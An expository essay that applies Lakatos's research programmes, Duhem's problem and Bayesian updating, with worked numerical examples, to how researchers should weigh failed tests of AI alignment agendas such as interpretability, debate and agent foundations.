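# Prior beliefs and disagreement in judging AI alignment research agendas

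## Research agendas, their core claims and degrees of belief

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Many researchers work within a research agenda, a sustained line of work whose members share a bet about what will succeed. Some study the internal activity of neural networks, some have AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and some develop mathematical theories of idealised agents. The systems they worry about most do not exist yet, so evidence for or against an agenda comes mostly from tests on weaker systems. Researchers often disagree about what a given test shows.

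Suppose a team builds a tool to detect when a language model is lying from the model's internal activity. In its first serious trial, the tool misses most of the lies. Two equally well-informed researchers read the write-up. One decides that the approach does not work and moves to another agenda, while the other decides that the team picked poor test cases and carries on almost as confident as before. One of them may be making a mistake, or both may be responding sensibly. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of science and a little probability theory.

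### Hard core and protective belt

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos held that in science we should judge research programmes, which are sequences of theories that share the same central claims. He called these claims the hard core, and he called the auxiliary hypotheses that researchers need to make predictions the protective belt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* entry, the core is hard to refute because researchers are reluctant to give it up and because it often has no observable consequences on its own. For example, astronomers cannot predict what they will see in the night sky from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone. They also need the positions, masses and velocities of the planets.

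When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the auxiliary assumptions in the belt around it. In a 1968 paper, Lakatos imagined a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find no such planet, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, he can still blame the theory behind its instruments. Confirming any of these guesses would count as a triumph for Newton's theory, but no failure forces him to give the theory up.

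Lakatos thought some such defences were better than others. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and rivals did not, and if some of those predictions come true. His favourite example was Edmond Halley's use of Newtonian mechanics to predict the return of a comet. According to Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, the comet returned seventy-two years later, where Halley had said it would. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Researchers then adjust the belt only to accommodate what they already know.

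The distinction is useful but loose, and it offers little help to a researcher deciding whether to give up on a programme this year. Lakatos later widened "new" to include facts that people already knew, as long as researchers had not designed the change to explain them. He did not say how to measure degeneration or when it becomes fatal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* entry. He also thought that a degenerating programme could recover, and that a young one might need decades to produce anything.

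### What a failed prediction refutes

The freedom to alter the belt rests on a point of logic that Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, made early in the twentieth century. Let T be the core of an agenda, H an auxiliary hypothesis and O an observation that the two together predict. A failed test then has this form:

1. If T and H are both true, then O occurs.
2. O does not occur.
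3. Therefore T and H are not both true.

The conclusion is that T is false, H is false, or both are, and in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

Duhem's own example was a nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of fast particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this refuted the whole group of assumptions behind the particle theory's prediction, including assumptions about how water acts on particles of light, and not the particle hypothesis alone. He thought physicists could have kept that hypothesis by changing other assumptions if they had cared to.

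In the lie-detection example, T might be the claim that lie-detection tools can be made reliable. One auxiliary assumption is that the test cases are lies of the relevant sort. Arb Research, in its third annual review of technical AI safety, notes that some work on detecting deception requires an intention to deceive, while other work tests only whether a model states something it believes to be false. A detector built for intentional deception could fail on a test set that also includes statements the model believes to be false but makes without intending to deceive, and that failure would not be evidence against T.

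Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* entry gives an example of each from astronomy. When Uranus did not follow its Newtonian orbit, astronomers dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, they postulated another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them which assumption to give up. These cases suggest that good sense offers little guidance in advance, since Vulcan was the kind of guess that had just succeeded with Neptune.

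### How far confidence should fall

The Bayesian approach specifies how much a failed test should lower a person's confidence, which neither Lakatos nor Duhem does. It treats degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1 and prescribes how they should change with evidence. Lakatos would not have welcomed combining this approach with his own, because he held that how strongly people believe a theory has no bearing on its scientific value. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, states that Lakatos was not a Bayesian, though two of his students, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, became leading ones. But some account of degrees of belief is hard to avoid when the question is how confident a person should be.

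Bayesians give two kinds of argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. The first is that someone whose degrees of belief break the axioms will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The second is that such degrees of belief are less accurate than they could be. Hartmann adds that the arguments for the Bayesian updating rule are more controversial than those for the axioms.

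A person's prior is their degree of belief in a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their degree of belief afterwards. The likelihood, which is easy to confuse with the posterior, is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. In a medical test, the likelihood is the chance that a sick patient tests positive, while the posterior is the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick, which also depends on how common the disease is. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

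Let E be the negative result. In the odds form, which Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* page sets out, the rule is:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T × P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)

The ratio on the right is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the failure was under each hypothesis. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

In an invented example, researcher A gives T a probability of 0.8 before the detector fails. She thinks the detector had a 0.2 chance of failing if T is true and a 0.8 chance if T is false. The Bayes factor is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so her odds on T fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and her probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The table compares her with two colleagues, whose numbers are also invented.

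| Researcher | Prior for T | Chance of failure if T is true | Chance of failure if T is false | Bayes factor | Posterior for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A and C agree about how to interpret the experiment. Each divides the odds by four, and they end far apart only because they started far apart. A and B started with the same odds but disagree about the experiment, because B expected an early detector to fail more often than not even if the approach is sound. The two disagreements can look alike from outside, but to settle them, A needs to discuss the test with B and the reasons for their different priors with C.

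The gap between A and B widens as failures accumulate. After three such results, A is at about 0.06 and B at about 0.63. Multiplying the Bayes factors in this way is valid only if the tests are independent given whether T is true. If three trials reuse one badly labelled set of examples, they are not independent, and the second and third should move A much less than the first.

If T and H together rule out the failure, the failure can occur under T only if H is false. So if B gives the failure a probability of 0.6 under T, B must also think that H is at least 60 percent likely to be false if T is true. It is fair to ask whether B thought so before seeing the result. John Dorling's 1979 treatment of Duhem's problem explicitly includes H in the calculation.

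Another problem with the chance of failure if T is false is that "not-T" covers every hypothesis incompatible with T, including those nobody has formulated. Hartmann points out that an unformulated theory has no prior probability of its own and that nobody knows what it would predict. The 0.8 in the table is therefore partly a guess about possibilities that none of the three researchers has in mind.

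### Three alignment agendas

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally. In the ambitious form of this agenda, which Arb Research lists as reverse engineering, they break a model into interacting components, describe what each computes, and check the description by intervening on the model. The core claim is that this understanding can become good enough to predict how advanced models will behave in new situations and to find dangerous goals in them. Some of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a sparse combination of features that researchers hope are meaningful. One auxiliary assumption is that these features are the units in which the network really computes.

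In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The core claim, in Arb Research's wording, is that "it's easier to compellingly argue for true claims than for false claims", at least in the limit, so people can get trustworthy work from debaters they do not trust. Testing this claim on present models requires the further assumption that the debaters are skilled enough, and the judges attentive enough, for true claims to show this advantage.

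Researchers in agent foundations try to define mathematically what an agent is, what it means for one to optimise something, and what it means for one to be aligned, whatever the agent is made of. The agenda's core claim is that such a theory is attainable and would help people design AI systems that remain safe even as they reflect on and modify themselves. One auxiliary assumption is that the idealised agents in the theorems resemble, in the respects that matter, the systems that companies will build.

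### A core that is a forecast

These cores differ from Newton's. The law of gravitation describes nature, and it was as true or false in 1700 as in 1900. The core of an alignment agenda is more often a forecast that people can make the agenda work before AI systems arrive that would be dangerous without it. Such a forecast can become less probable even if no experiment goes against it, because time passes without progress or AI capabilities advance faster than expected. Copernican astronomers waited nearly three centuries, until 1838, for instruments good enough to detect the shift in the stars' apparent positions that their theory implied. An alignment agenda that needed even a tenth of that time might well miss its deadline even if its scientific claims were true.

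Whether the forecast comes true also depends partly on what people do about it, whereas Mercury's orbit did not depend on how many astronomers studied it. If everyone leaves an agenda, its core claim becomes false more or less by default.

Tests on present models also rely on the assumption that the results will transfer to more capable ones. Some researchers think they mostly will, and others think the results may be almost uninformative about future systems, so both successes and failures on today's systems can be dismissed. Physicists face a similar problem with black hole radiation, which nobody can observe directly. Hartmann discusses attempts to confirm claims about it through experiments on a different system, such as an ultracold gas, and concludes that indirect confirmation is possible in principle under certain conditions. In alignment, researchers have to argue for the link between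 the system they test and the future system, and the strength of that link limits how much any one result should change anyone's beliefs.

How broadly someone states an agenda's core claim also matters. For interpretability, the claim could be that sparse autoencoders find the right features, that complete reverse engineering is feasible in time, or only that looking inside models will contribute substantially to safety. Arb Research gives separate entries to sparse decomposition, reverse engineering and a "pragmatic" style, in which researchers apply lightweight tools to concrete safety problems without aiming for a complete account of the model. If a narrow claim implies a broader one, the broader one is at least as probable. A failed test might reasonably lower someone's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 for the claim about sparse autoencoders, and from 0.85 to 0.8 for interpretability as a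 whole. That person could truthfully report either a large change of mind or almost none, so degrees of belief before and after a test are comparable only if they refer to the same claim.

### Belief, funding and personal choice

Even when an agenda's core claims are clearly specified, "I still back this agenda" can mean that those claims are probably true, that the agenda deserves more effort at the margin, or that the speaker in particular should work on it. People switch between these judgements in conversation, and evidence relevant to one may be barely relevant to another.

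The philosopher Larry Laudan drew part of this distinction in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving problems fastest. These can be different traditions, so scientists can rationally work on something they do not yet believe.

Funders also need to consider what one more person or grant would add, which Laudan's rule does not settle. Suppose an agenda with 500 researchers has a 40 percent chance of success, and one more researcher would raise it by 0.01 percentage points. Another agenda has ten researchers and a 5 percent chance, which one more would raise by 0.1 percentage points. If success would be equally valuable in both, the next researcher does ten times as much good in the second agenda, even though it is more likely to fail. Such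 an imbalance in numbers is plausible, since Arb Research puts the staff working on iterative alignment, in which companies' own training teams tune their models' outputs, at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Someone could be optimistic about that work and still want the next grant to go elsewhere.

Which agenda a person chooses to work on also depends on their skills and circumstances. A mathematician who gives agent foundations a one in ten chance of success may reasonably prefer it to an experimental agenda she considers three times as likely to succeed, if she would be a poor experimenter. A doctoral student may stay with a project because leaving would set them back two years.

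So the researcher who left after the detector failed and the one who stayed may assign T the same probability. In a 1973 talk, Lakatos said that "it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to turn it round, provided that the record stays public. This allows researchers to keep working on a programme, but it doesn't justify confidence in its core. In the same talk, he called blind commitment to a theory an intellectual crime. A researcher can respect both remarks by staying with the agenda and giving a low number when asked how likely its core is to be true.

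## The argument that keeping faith after failed tests can be rational

Lakatos allowed researchers to keep working on a programme in trouble, but he gave them no grounds for staying confident in its core claims. Dorling, a philosopher of science, argued that they should sometimes stay confident too. In the abstract of his 1979 paper, he wrote that a failed prediction can have "astonishingly little effect" on how strongly scientists believe those claims. His argument uses only the odds rule and an estimate of how well rivals to the core claims account for the failure.

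### A discrepancy in the moon's motion

Dorling's main example is the moon's gradual acceleration in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for the observed acceleration, and scientists took the agreement as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, yet scientists treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, describes the episode as almost a controlled experiment, because the same observations counted first as a success and then as a failure.

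Here the core T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used. The auxiliary H is the assumption that nothing alters the earth's rate of rotation enough to matter. Astronomers timed the moon by the earth's rotation, so if tidal friction slows the earth, the moon appears to speed up. E is the moon's observed acceleration, which T and H together rule out. Dorling gives a typical astronomer of the time a prior of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for H. These numbers are guesses about how such an astronomer would have bet, and Dorling asks only that the conclusion hold under reasonable changes to them.

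The derivation has four steps.

1. Split the likelihood according to whether H is true. Dorling assumes that T and H are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Then P(E | T) = P(E | T and H) × P(H) + P(E | T and not-H) × P(not-H). The same holds with not-T in place of T.
2. T and H together rule out E, so P(E | T and H) = 0.
3. If H is false, some unknown influence is disturbing the earth's rotation. E then has the same probability, q, whether T is true or false.
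4. If H is true and T is false, only a rival theory that makes the moon speed up by itself can account for E. Let r be the share of belief in rivals that falls on such theories. Even these have only a probability q of giving an acceleration of the right size, so P(E | not-T and H) = r × q.

Putting these into the Bayes factor gives:

P(E | T) / P(E | not-T) = q × P(not-H) / (r × q × P(H) + q × P(not-H))

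Dividing top and bottom by q × P(not-H) leaves Dorling's formula:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T / (1 + r × odds of H)

The same steps for the auxiliary give:

posterior odds of H = r × P(not-T) × prior odds of H

The quantity q no longer appears in the formula. In 1979 Dorling had set it at 1/20, his estimate of the chance that an unspecified disturbance would match the observed acceleration in direction and to within 10 percent in size. He had thought the precision of astronomy helped to produce his result, but the later derivation showed him that it did not. The failure of a purely qualitative prediction would shift belief in the same way.

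Dorling puts r at 1/50, or 2 percent, which he considers generous to the rivals. Most serious alternatives to Newton's theory in the mid-nineteenth century predicted no long-term acceleration either. Some theories in which gravity takes time to travel did predict one, but Laplace had shown that in an attractive class of them it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. The 2 percent is a share of a typical scientist's belief, including belief in rivals that nobody had yet formulated, rather than a count of theories.

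With these numbers, the odds of H are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the divisor is 1 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 1.03. The odds of T fall from 9 to about 8.74, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds of H fall from 1.5 to 0.003, so its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

Adding up the possibilities shows why the result lowers the probability of H so much more than that of T. Before the result, the astronomer gives 0.54 to T and H both being true, and the result eliminates that combination. She gives 0.36 to T being true and H false, and 0.04 to both being false. She gives the remaining 0.06 to H being true and T false, but only a fiftieth of this, 0.0012, is for rivals of T that yield the acceleration. The surviving probabilities add up to 0.4012. T is true in 0.36 of that total, while H is true in only 0.0012, so the auxiliary is almost certainly false and the core theory is still probably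 true. In this case the astronomers were right to blame H, since tidal friction does slow the earth.

### Why the rivals matter more than the prior

T can survive the failed test even when its prior is lower than H's. Dorling thought in 1979 that the difference between T's prior of 0.9 and H's prior of 0.6 mattered a good deal. In the typescript he reverses the priors, giving the core T 0.6 and the auxiliary H 0.9, and the failure still counts almost entirely against H. The first three rows of the table are his cases, and the last two apply his formula with r set to 1, so that every rival predicts the failure outright.

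| Prior for core | Prior for auxiliary | Share of rivals predicting the failure (r) | Posterior for core | Posterior for auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When r is 1, the less probable of the two hypotheses loses more probability, as most people would expect. The same numbers come from learning only that T and H are not both true, which is all that Duhem's logic shows. The difference between 0.78 and 0.897 in the moon case therefore comes entirely from the added information that the rivals did no better than Newton.

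The fall from 0.9 to 0.75 in the third row is substantial, even though it looks mild. It cuts the odds from 9 to 3. Dorling warns that the probability scale is misleading near its ends. For example, a hypothesis that goes from 0.95 to 0.85 has become three times as likely to be false, and so has one that goes from 0.75 to 0.25.

The divisor in his formula does not contain the prior of T. A sceptic who gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.1 would also lose almost nothing, ending at 0.097. The formula therefore leaves a person's confidence almost unchanged, whatever it was before the test, and the grounds for that confidence have to come from earlier evidence. Philosophers disagree about how high the prior should be. Abner Shimony advised fairly low priors for any hypothesis under discussion, to leave room for alternatives nobody has thought of, whereas Dorling's 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for all the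 alternatives combined.

Part of this disagreement may concern what T covers. Dorling thinks that whether a scientist gave Newtonian theory a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 depends mostly on how broadly we state the theory, because no nineteenth-century scientist was committed to its being exact at every distance and speed. H, by contrast, is a definite claim about the earth, and he thinks scientists' confidence in it could have ranged from a little under one half to about 0.99.

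### Marx, Freud and rivals that predicted the failure

*The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reproduces a passage from Dorling's 1979 paper in which he describes his aim as attacking the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos and others to refutations. He thought this attitude was justified only if the core of a research programme was substantially more probable than one half and no plausible rival could readily explain the result. His later reversal of the priors weakened the first condition and left the second as the more important one.

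On Dorling's reading, it was not rational to keep faith in Karl Marx's theory after its prediction failed. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism, and they rose. A Marxist can blame an auxiliary assumption, for example that workers would not gain bargaining power within the system. But Marx needed that assumption to predict the revolution, so he must have been almost certain of it. The rise in living standards also had a probability close to 1 under rival theories. If we give Marx's theory a prior probability of 0.9, the auxiliary 0.99 and r the value 1, the theory's probability falls to about 0.08. With r at 0.02, it would have fallen only to 0.75.

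Dorling's other example is Sigmund Freud, who inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient had, as a small child, seen his parents having intercourse in a particular position. In Dorling's account, the parents denied it, and Freud could reply that they had repressed the memory. But if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, anyone would expect them to deny it. Dorling mistakenly attributes the dream to Little Hans, who was a different patient, but this does not affect the probabilistic point.

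Alignment agendas may often be closer to Marx's position than to Newton's. In the lie-detection example, the main rival to "these tools can be made reliable" is that they cannot, and on that view a failed trial is unsurprising even if the test cases were good. If a researcher gave the core a probability of 0.8 and the test cases 0.6, her confidence in the core would fall to about 0.62 if r is 1, but stay at about 0.80 if r is 0.02. To defend the higher figure, she would have to explain why sceptics should have expected this trial to succeed. She might manage this if, for example, sceptics had agreed beforehand that the tool would handle easy cases and fail only on harder ones.

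She might also set r low because nobody has worked out a detailed alternative. This reason has some merit. Hartmann presents a theorem, proved with Richard Dawid and Jan Sprenger, showing that failure to find alternatives to a theory can raise the theory's probability. It applies when people are unsure how many alternatives exist, and when a larger number would make the theory less likely to be true and the search less likely to fail. In a young field where few people have searched, the search would be fairly likely to fail even if many alternatives existed, so its failure should raise the theory's probability only slightly.

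### Failures that count for little, and failures that help

A faulty test can easily hide a real effect but may be much less likely to produce a false one. Dorling uses this difference to explain two physics experiments that reached opposite results when testing Bell's inequality, a limit on how strongly measurements on pairs of particles can be correlated. Quantum theory predicts that some pairs will exceed the limit. Local hidden variable theories, in which the particles carry definite instructions and nothing influences them faster than light, predict that none will.

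Richard Holt's experiment went against quantum theory, and John Clauser's later one supported it. Dorling supposes that both men hoped to refute quantum theory and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's, which he suspects is close to the truth. He starts with a probability of 0.45 that quantum theory is true and 0.8 that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to detect the correlations the theory predicts. Holt's result lowers the first probability to 0.14. It also lowers the second to 0.69, because an insensitive apparatus was certain to miss the correlations, while a sensitive one would have missed them only if quantum theory was false. In Dorling's view, this explains why Holt did not publish the result he had hoped for.

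Dorling starts with a confidence of only 0.5 in Clauser's apparatus and supposes that Clauser's early data had a 1 percent chance of being a fluke. Even so, the data raise the probability of quantum theory from 0.14 to 0.89 and lower confidence in Holt's apparatus to below 0.1. If Dorling is right about what the two men hoped for, they accepted the evidence even though it went against their hopes and against the equipment they trusted more. The calculation supports keeping a belief after a null result that a poor test would have produced anyway, but it requires a large change of mind after a positive result that a poor test was very unlikely to produce.

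A failed prediction can even raise the probability of the core. Step 3 of the derivation assumed that once H is false, E is as probable under the rivals as under T. That assumption breaks down when the result is wrong in detail but still resembles what T predicted. Without it, the formula becomes:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T × P(E | T and not-H) / (P(E | not-T and not-H) + P(E | not-T and H) × odds of H)

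The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. It found the expected effect, but its size was wrong by a factor of 2. The calculation was too simple to contain an error, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the discrepancy. Dorling therefore puts the odds against an unknown cause at 1,000 to 1 or more. But without circulating currents, there was hardly any reason to expect such an effect. If its probability under rival theories was, for illustration, 1 in 100,000, the result raises the odds of the core idea about a hundredfold. Physicists did take the result as strong support, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

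An agenda's proponents can claim this kind of support when a tool misses its target but shows a pattern that no one would have expected without the agenda's core assumptions. Partial success alone is not enough. If a detector catches 60 percent of lies and its designers predicted 90, the result helps them only if it is harder to explain assuming the approach does not work than assuming it does.

### Lakatos in Bayesian terms

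Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, students of Lakatos who became Bayesians, took up Dorling's method in their 1989 book *Scientific Reasoning*. They claimed that Bayes' theorem answers the questions about Duhem's problem that Lakatos left open. Mayo (1996) rejects this claim in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* because scientists with different starting beliefs could use the same method to reach the opposite verdict.

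One of those questions was why scientists give more weight to a programme's successes than to its failures. The moon case offers an answer, because for a time scientists believed that the observation agreed with the prediction. *The Duhem Problem* reports that, on Dorling's numbers, this apparent success raises the probability of the core from 0.9 to 0.996 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.964. The success multiplies the core's odds by about 30, while the failure divides them by only 1.03. The size of this asymmetry depends on the prediction being precise. If the core and the auxiliary are both true, the match was certain, but a disturbance of unknown size had only a 1 in 20 chance of producing it. So the asymmetry that Lakatos described need not come from bias.

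In Howson and Urbach's own main example, the core hypothesis turned out to be false. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine measured 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout and his supporters blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach give Prout's hypothesis a starting probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. After the chlorine result, these fall to 0.878 and 0.073. If the hypothesis starts at 0.7, the results are 0.65 and 0.21. These figures imply that they took the chlorine measurement to be twice as probable if Prout was right and the methods were inaccurate as it was if Prout was wrong. This is reasonable, since measurement errors around a true value of 36 would tend to give a number close to 36.

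Prout was nevertheless wrong. Natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, which nineteenth-century chemists could not separate. His supporters may still have reasoned well, since a well-founded probability of 0.878 leaves roughly one chance in eight of error. *The Duhem Problem* raises two better objections. Chemists on the Continent had been sceptical from the start, so 0.9 describes only some of the people involved. The measurements that suggested whole numbers to Prout came from the same methods as the chlorine figure, so anyone who decided that the methods were poor should have lost some confidence in the hypothesis as well. In Bayesian terms, T and H were not independent, but the calculation treated them as if they were.

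Michael Redhead, a philosopher of physics, published *A Bayesian Reconstruction of the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* in 1980. Like Dorling, he recast Lakatos in Bayesian terms, but the two did not always agree on which probabilities to use. Dorling records a dispute about the Lamb shift, a small difference between energy levels in hydrogen that quantum theory predicts with great accuracy. Suppose that theory and experiment agree to twelve decimal places, and the thirteenth then agrees too. Redhead gave this a probability of 1/10 if quantum theory is false, because there are ten possible digits. Dorling thought it should be close to 1, because any plausible rival would have to explain why the quantum calculations had worked so well until then, and it would be odd for such a rival to diverge from them at exactly the thirteenth place. If quantum theory makes the agreement certain,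 the result multiplies the theory's odds by ten using Redhead's figure, but hardly changes them using Dorling's. Bayesians who agree about the method can therefore differ tenfold on how much a result counts because they disagree about what rival theories predict.

### A long run of failures

Dorling's formula covers one failed test, but an agenda's supporters may face many. He wrote in 1979 that a theory should be able to survive "a long succession of refutations" with only an occasional success. Whether a theory can survive this way depends on how its rivals' successes are distributed.

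This extension of the moon case uses invented assumptions. The core starts with a probability of 0.9 and faces a series of tests, all of which fail. Each test relies on a new auxiliary with a probability of 0.6, independent of the core, its rivals and every other auxiliary. A rival either predicts a given failure outright or, like the core, can accommodate it only if that test's auxiliary is false.

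Under these assumptions, a hypothesis that predicts the failure gains on one that does not by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Suppose that a single rival holds 2 percent of the belief in rivals, which is 0.002 of all belief, and that it predicts every failure. After n failures the probability of the core is:

0.9 / (0.998 + 0.002 × 2.5ⁿ)

Suppose instead that the belief in rivals is split equally among fifty of them, and that each predicts a different one of the first fifty failures. The probability of the core is then 0.9 / (1 + 0.003n), for n up to 50.

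| Failures so far | Core, if one rival predicts them all | Core, if fifty rivals predict one each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 88.7% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 88.4% |
| 7 | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 87.4% |
| 50 | close to 0 | 78.3% |

After one failure, a believer in the core cannot tell the two situations apart, and for the next few she can still think that little has changed. If one rival predicted all the failures, her confidence collapses between the fifth and the tenth. She therefore needs to track which alternatives predicted the failures as well as how many there were.

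The assumptions are strong. To keep the core after fifty failures, she must accept that fifty auxiliaries, each of which she thought more likely true than false, were all false. Before the tests, she would have given that a probability of about one in 10²⁰. The core survives in the calculation because most of the rivals also required this unlikely run of false auxiliaries. A real person would start to suspect that her auxiliaries were less reliable than she had thought, or that they shared a common fault. She would also wonder whether she had left out a rival, such as the hypothesis that the whole approach does not work, which would have led her to expect every failure.

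If she blames the same auxiliary each time, only the first failure lowers the core's probability, to 0.897, and it leaves the auxiliary at 0.003. Further failures of the same kind don't count against the core, because everyone already expects them. But she has also given up the assumption she needed to derive the prediction. If, for example, interpretability researchers decide that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not the units in which a network computes, they can no longer use the assumption that those features are the units to test their core. They need a new auxiliary and a new prediction, and if that prediction fails too, it counts as a new failure.

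Under some conditions, a core can keep most of its probability through an endless run of failed tests. In the simplest case, no rival with any probability makes the failures more likely than the core does. Then r is zero every time, the divisor is 1, and a thousand failures leave the core at 0.9. This can also happen if there are infinitely many rivals and each predicts only one failure. Together they start with a probability of 0.1 and can grow to at most 0.25 relative to the core's 0.9, so the core never falls below 78 percent. More generally, if we recalculate r before each test, the core keeps a positive probability forever as long as the sum of r × odds of H over all the tests is finite.

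These conditions rule out most of the cases people have in mind when they say an agenda can survive any number of failures. With only fifty rivals, each would eventually have to predict a second failure and then a third. If they predicted failures in rotation, the core's probability would be 59 percent after a hundred failures and would fall below one half at the 115th. Any rival that starts with a positive probability, however small, will eventually overtake the core if it keeps predicting the failures outright and does no worse than the core elsewhere.

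### Priors of exactly 0 and 1

Someone with a prior of exactly 1 for the core is an exception. Her odds are infinite, and dividing them by any finite number leaves them infinite. Calculating with probabilities gives the same result, because she assigns zero probability to rivals, so P(E) equals P(E | T) and the posterior of T is 1 whatever E is. The formula for the auxiliary contains P(not-T), which is now zero, so each failed test makes her certain that the auxiliary was false.

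No number of failed tests can lower a prior of 1, whereas raising a prior that stays below 1 only delays the change of mind by a few tests. If the single rival from the previous example still holds 2 percent of the belief not given to the core, a core that starts at 0.9 falls below one half at the seventh failure, one that starts at 0.999 at the twelfth, and one that starts at 0.999999 at the twentieth.

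Likewise, no evidence can raise a prior of 0. A researcher can hold such a prior without being dogmatic, because if she divides all her belief among the alternatives she can name, she has in effect given 0 to everything else. Her belief in an unnamed alternative will then stay at 0 even after a run of failures that only that alternative would explain.

The axioms of probability permit priors of 0 and 1 for claims that evidence could in principle settle, so a person who holds such priors is not inconsistent. She can become inconsistent if she gives probability 1 to both the core and the auxiliary, because she has then given probability 0 to the failure, and applying Bayes' rule when it occurs requires dividing by zero. If she is certain of the core but not the auxiliary, the rule never requires her to change her mind about the core. But her confidence after the tests is then just the confidence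 she had before them, so an outsider learns nothing about the agenda from the fact that it survived.

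## The objection that the calculation can excuse any loyalty

A prior of exactly 1 is easy to recognise and discount. Critics of Dorling's method worry more about moderate numbers, because a person can choose them after a failed test so that the probability of the core barely falls. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, uses the name "Dorling's Homework Problem" for the exercise of taking a case in which scientists blamed an auxiliary and finding probabilities that lead to the same verdict.

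Mayo points out that anyone can also choose probabilities that put the blame on the core. Dorling had swapped the priors of the core and the auxiliary and found that the auxiliary still took most of the blame. Mayo swaps the likelihoods as well. Dorling's astronomer thinks the moon's observed acceleration is fifty times as probable if the auxiliary is false as if the auxiliary is true and Newton is wrong, and she ends with a probability of 0.897 for the core and 0.003 for the auxiliary. A colleague whose priors and likelihoods are swapped ends with those two numbers reversed. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and the rule does not determine whose starting numbers were warranted.

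Mayo agrees that a failed prediction points to a fault in an auxiliary hypothesis when there is a great deal of evidence for the core, little evidence either way about the auxiliary, and no other plausible explanation of the result. The Bayesian version requires only that the scientist believe these conditions hold, and she objects that the belief may be unfounded. She also doubts that anyone can recover the likelihoods. Astronomers who already know about the acceleration have to imagine the odds they would have given it before its discovery, and she says she has no idea how to assign such odds.

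In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011), the philosopher of science John Norton finds the same flexibility elsewhere in Bayesian work. He takes an example from Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to know whether past instances support the next one. Suppose there are three swans, each white or not white. If all eight combinations are equally probable, seeing two white swans leaves the chance that the third is white at one half. Carnap did not like that result, so he changed the starting probabilities to favour swans that resemble each other. If, for example, the number of white swans is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three, the chance rises to three quarters. The lesson that past cases support future ones therefore comes from the starting assumption rather than from the probability calculus.

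Hellman is more favourable in *Bayes and Beyond* (1997), where he develops the Bayesian account of the protective belt around reasonably successful theories and considers such accounts valuable despite their limitations. *Beyond Bayesianism*, a 1999 reply, argues that these accounts cannot explain why shifting blame from well-confirmed theories to auxiliaries is generally a good method. Explaining this would require a reason to believe that scientists' priors usually fall in the range where the method works. The demand is fair, because if the members of a field routinely underestimate how well rival theories predict their own theory's failures, they will blame its auxiliaries too often even if each of them calculates correctly.

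### Severe tests

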